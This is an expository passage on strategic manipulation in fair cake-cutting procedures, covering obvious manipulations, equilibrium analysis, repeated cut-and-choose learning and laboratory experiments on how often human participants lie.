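Because requiring truthfulness is so restrictive, some researchers ask only that no lie be plainly attractive. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) applies a standard that economists had proposed for other kinds of mechanisms. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or if its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. An agent can spot such a lie without knowing anything about the other agents.

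In cut-and-choose, an honest cutter always gets exactly 1/2. If she cuts very unevenly, her best result is almost the whole cake, so the lie is obvious. The last agent to inspect a slice in the last-diminisher procedure also has an obvious lie. Suppose she values the slice at 0.6 and a fair share is 1/3. If she follows the advice, she trims it to 1/3 and takes it. If she trims only a crumb, she takes almost 0.6 without any risk.

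Neither lie is obvious if all agents place their marks simultaneously, as in the query version of the procedure, and the centre asks each of the k remaining agents to mark off 1/k of the remaining cake. An honest agent's worst result is 1/n, and no strategy can guarantee more. Her best result is nearly the whole cake, which she gets if the others all claim tiny slices and leave, and no lie can improve on it. The procedure, which *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* calls "leftmost leaves", is therefore proportional and free of obvious manipulations.

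This standard does not account for outcomes between the best and worst cases. Bu and colleagues' safe lie, which can help an agent but never hurts her, works against the same family of procedures. They propose a stricter standard, under which every lie that could benefit an agent must also risk leaving her with less than 1/n. Two rules based on full reports meet it, one envy-free and the other proportional with connected pieces.

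### When everyone plays strategically

So far, only one agent at a time has chosen her best strategy, while the others answered honestly. If all agents know each other's valuations and each tries to get as much as possible, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only her own strategy.

In the equilibrium of cut-and-choose, Ann cuts at Bob's halfway point, 1/3. Bob is indifferent and takes the piece that Ann likes less, [0,1/3]. She gets 2/3 and he gets half, so the surplus goes to the cutter instead of the chooser. The division is still envy-free and proportional.

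*An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) extends this analysis to generalized cut-and-choose procedures, in which each instruction requires an agent either to cut somewhere within given intervals or to take one of several given pieces. The next step may depend only on the agents' choices and the left-to-right order of the cuts. The last-diminisher, Even–Paz and Selfridge–Conway procedures all fit this description. Agents do not report values to the centre, which makes strategies easier to analyse than in the Robertson–Webb model, where two procedures may ask the same questions and still divide the cake differently.

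An equilibrium may not exist. In a one-agent example from Brânzei and colleagues, the agent makes three cuts and may then take the interval between the first and second or between the second and third, provided that the cuts are in strictly increasing order. She wants the first cut at 0 and the second as close as possible to the third, but no point is closest, so she can always do slightly better. For every ε > 0, each of these procedures still has an equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. Exact equilibria also exist if the procedure may break ties between cuts at the same point based on everything that has happened so far.

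Proportionality holds approximately in equilibrium even when agents lie. If a procedure guarantees an honest agent 1/n, she can always get at least that by answering honestly. So in an equilibrium where no agent can gain more than ε by switching strategies, she must get at least 1/n − ε.

The argument doesn't work for envy-freeness, because an agent who could end her envy by answering honestly won't do so if it gives her a share she values less. Brânzei and colleagues construct an equilibrium of the Selfridge-Conway procedure in which one agent envies another, even though honest play never leads to envy.

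Strategic play can also remove envy. In *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Miltersen study Dubins and Spanier's procedure, assuming that each agent calls when a slice reaches a value she fixed in advance. Every equilibrium then gives an envy-free division. In the running example, suppose Bob waits for a slice worth 6/11 to him, Ann for one worth 4/11 to her and Carol for one worth 9/22 to her. Bob and Ann are both ready to call at the point 4/11, and Bob gets the slice if he wins ties with Ann. Ann and Carol are then both ready at the point 8/11, and Ann gets the slice if she wins ties with Carol.

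| Agent | Honest share | Its value to her or him | Equilibrium share | Its value to her or him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | [0,2/9] | 1/3 | [0,4/11] | 6/11 |
| Ann | [2/9,5/9] | 1/3 | [4/11,8/11] | 4/11 |
| Carol | [5/9,1] | 2/3 | [8/11,1] | 9/22 |

If Bob held out for more, Ann would take [0,4/11], Carol would take the next slice, and he would get [8/11,1], worth 3/22 to him. If Ann held out, Carol would take the middle slice and leave Ann 3/11. Unlike in the honest division, nobody envies anybody, but Carol loses much of her surplus.

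Brânzei and colleagues also designed a generalized cut-and-choose procedure whose equilibrium divisions are exactly the envy-free divisions into connected pieces. They left open whether this is possible when the agents' strategies must also be in equilibrium from every later point in the procedure, which rules out empty threats.

All these results assume that agents know each other's valuations. Brânzei and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that agents can now obtain a lot of past data about each other.

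### Dividing the same cake again and again

A cutter who doesn't know the chooser's tastes can learn them from his choices. Suppose Ann and Bob divide identical cakes, one each day. Ann always cuts, and Bob always takes the piece he prefers. Ann can search for his halfway point by repeated halving.

| Day | Ann's cut | Piece Bob takes | Ann's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Left | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1/4 | Right | 0.250 |
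| 3 | 3/8 | Left | 0.625 |
| 4 | 5/16 | Right | 0.313 |
| 5 | 11/32 | Left | 0.656 |

If she stays with 11/32 from then on, she gets 0.656 every day. After six days she has 3 in total, the same as honest cuts would have given her, and from the seventh day she has more.

Bob can fight back by sometimes taking the piece he likes less. At 11/32 he loses very little by doing so, because he values the pieces at 33/64 and 31/64. Ann loses 5/16 of the cake that day, and Bob's choice suggests to her that his halfway point is further right. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (2024) studies how effective such resistance can be. It measures Ann's regret, which is how much less she gets over T days than if she had known Bob's valuation and cut at the best point every day. Bob's regret is what he loses by not always taking his preferred piece.

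Ann can counter this by cutting at each test point many times and going by Bob's majority choice, so that he has to lie often to mislead her. If his regret grows no faster than T^α for some α < 1, she can keep hers to roughly T^((1+α)/2). Her average share per day then approaches what she would get if she had known his valuation from the start. To stop her, Bob has to accept losses that grow in proportion to the number of days, but he can still average at least about half while holding her to about half.

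A cutter can gain more by exploiting the chooser when she can make more cuts. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) studies the case where she makes k cuts a day and groups the intervals into two pieces. Suppose the chooser is Dan, with density 3/2 on the middle half of the cake and 1/2 elsewhere. His halfway point is the same as Ann's, so she gains nothing extra with a single cut. With two cuts, she can offer him a piece slightly larger than [1/3,2/3], which he values at just over half, and keep almost 2/3. But to do this she has to know how his value is spread over the cake, which she can't learn from one halfway point.

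The rules can also protect the chooser. In the simplest scheme of Tamuz and colleagues, the cutter must repeat all of the previous day's cuts and divide each of the resulting segments in two. Suppose Bob took the left half on the first day. On the second day, Carol must cut at 1/2 again, and she adds cuts at 1/4 and 3/4. Bob chooses either [0,1/4] and [1/2,3/4], or [1/4,1/2] and [3/4,1]. Both options contain part of the left half, so Carol can't tell from his first choice which he will prefer.

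On every later day, all the pieces he has chosen so far share some slice. All his value might lie in that slice, and the next cut splits it between the two options. The scheme needs 2,036 cuts over ten days, so Tamuz and colleagues developed the version with three cuts a day, which adjusts the compulsory cuts to his past choices. If the rules must fix these cuts in advance, no constant number a day is enough for a one-dimensional cake, but three are enough for a two-dimensional one.

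### How people behave in the laboratory

Kyropoulou and colleagues know of only one modern use of a cake-cutting procedure. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed proposes an area large enough for two operations of equal estimated value, and an international authority decides which part to reserve. To see how people behave in cake-cutting procedures, the researchers ran two experiments, mostly with undergraduates.

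In the first experiment, at the University of Essex in 2018, 133 people divided cakes with computer players that always answered honestly, though the participants did not know this. In the second, at Mannheim and Heidelberg in 2019, 114 people divided cakes with each other. Each cake was a line on a screen. The parts a participant wanted were marked in green and worth 120 points in total, and participants' earnings depended on their points. Each group divided the same cake seven times, and participants saw the others' valuations only in the last two rounds.

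The table gives the average points of those who answered honestly and those who lied in the first experiment, and how often envy arose in each. A fair share is 60 points with two agents, 40 with three and 30 with four.

| Procedure | Agents | Points if honest | Points if lying | Envy, against computers | Envy, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | 60 | 86 | 7% | 4% |
| Cut midway between two marks | 2 | 90 | 80 | 18% | 24% |
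| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | 40 | 49 | 29% | 16% |
| Last diminisher | 3 | 40 | 42 | 49% | 19% |
| Simultaneous marks | 3 | 40 | 52 | 64% | 24% |
| Last diminisher | 4 | 30 | 45 | 55% | – |
| Simultaneous marks | 4 | 30 | 19 | 77% | – |
| Even–Paz | 4 | 32 | 22 | 93% | – |

Participants lied in at least 40% of cases under every procedure and in up to 85% under some. Selfridge and Conway's procedure was the only one in which honest answers consistently outnumbered lies. When participants played against computers, 56% of lies in four-agent procedures left the liar with less than the fair share that honest answers would have guaranteed, compared with 19% in two-agent procedures.

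Lying helped less against people. Liars scored lower on average than honest participants in five of the six procedures, although only some of the differences were statistically significant. The largest gaps were 11 points in the last-diminisher procedure and 10 in cut-and-choose. The cut-and-choose gap is misleading because half the participants were choosers, who do well by honestly taking the piece they prefer.

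The envy-free procedures produced less envy than the others even though people lied. Among the three-agent procedures, Selfridge and Conway's had an envy rate 28 percentage points lower when participants played against computers and 5 points lower when they played against people. The 5-point difference is weak evidence because there were only eight sessions, and it is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12) once the analysis accounts for people in the same session influencing each other. Envy was also more common in the first experiment because every participant there cut first, the position where envy is most likely.

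Participants lied more in later rounds, yet envy became rarer. Much of the early envy came from participants trying out cuts to see how the others would respond. In cut-and-choose against computers, cutters averaged 68 points in the first round, 82 in the fifth and 89 in the last, when they could see the other player's valuation.

But many learned badly. If a cutter's partner takes the right-hand piece when she cuts at 0.3, his halfway point must be further right, so a cut at 0.25 is sure to leave her with a smaller piece. In the first experiment 76% of participants made a mistake of this kind at least once, as did 70% of cutters in the second. Some also took a trick from one procedure, such as cutting slightly to the right of the honest mark, and used it in another where it didn't work.

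These rates may overstate how much people would lie elsewhere. Kyropoulou and colleagues chose valuations that made lying profitable. They suggested honest cuts to the participants but also said that other strategies might earn more or fewer points.
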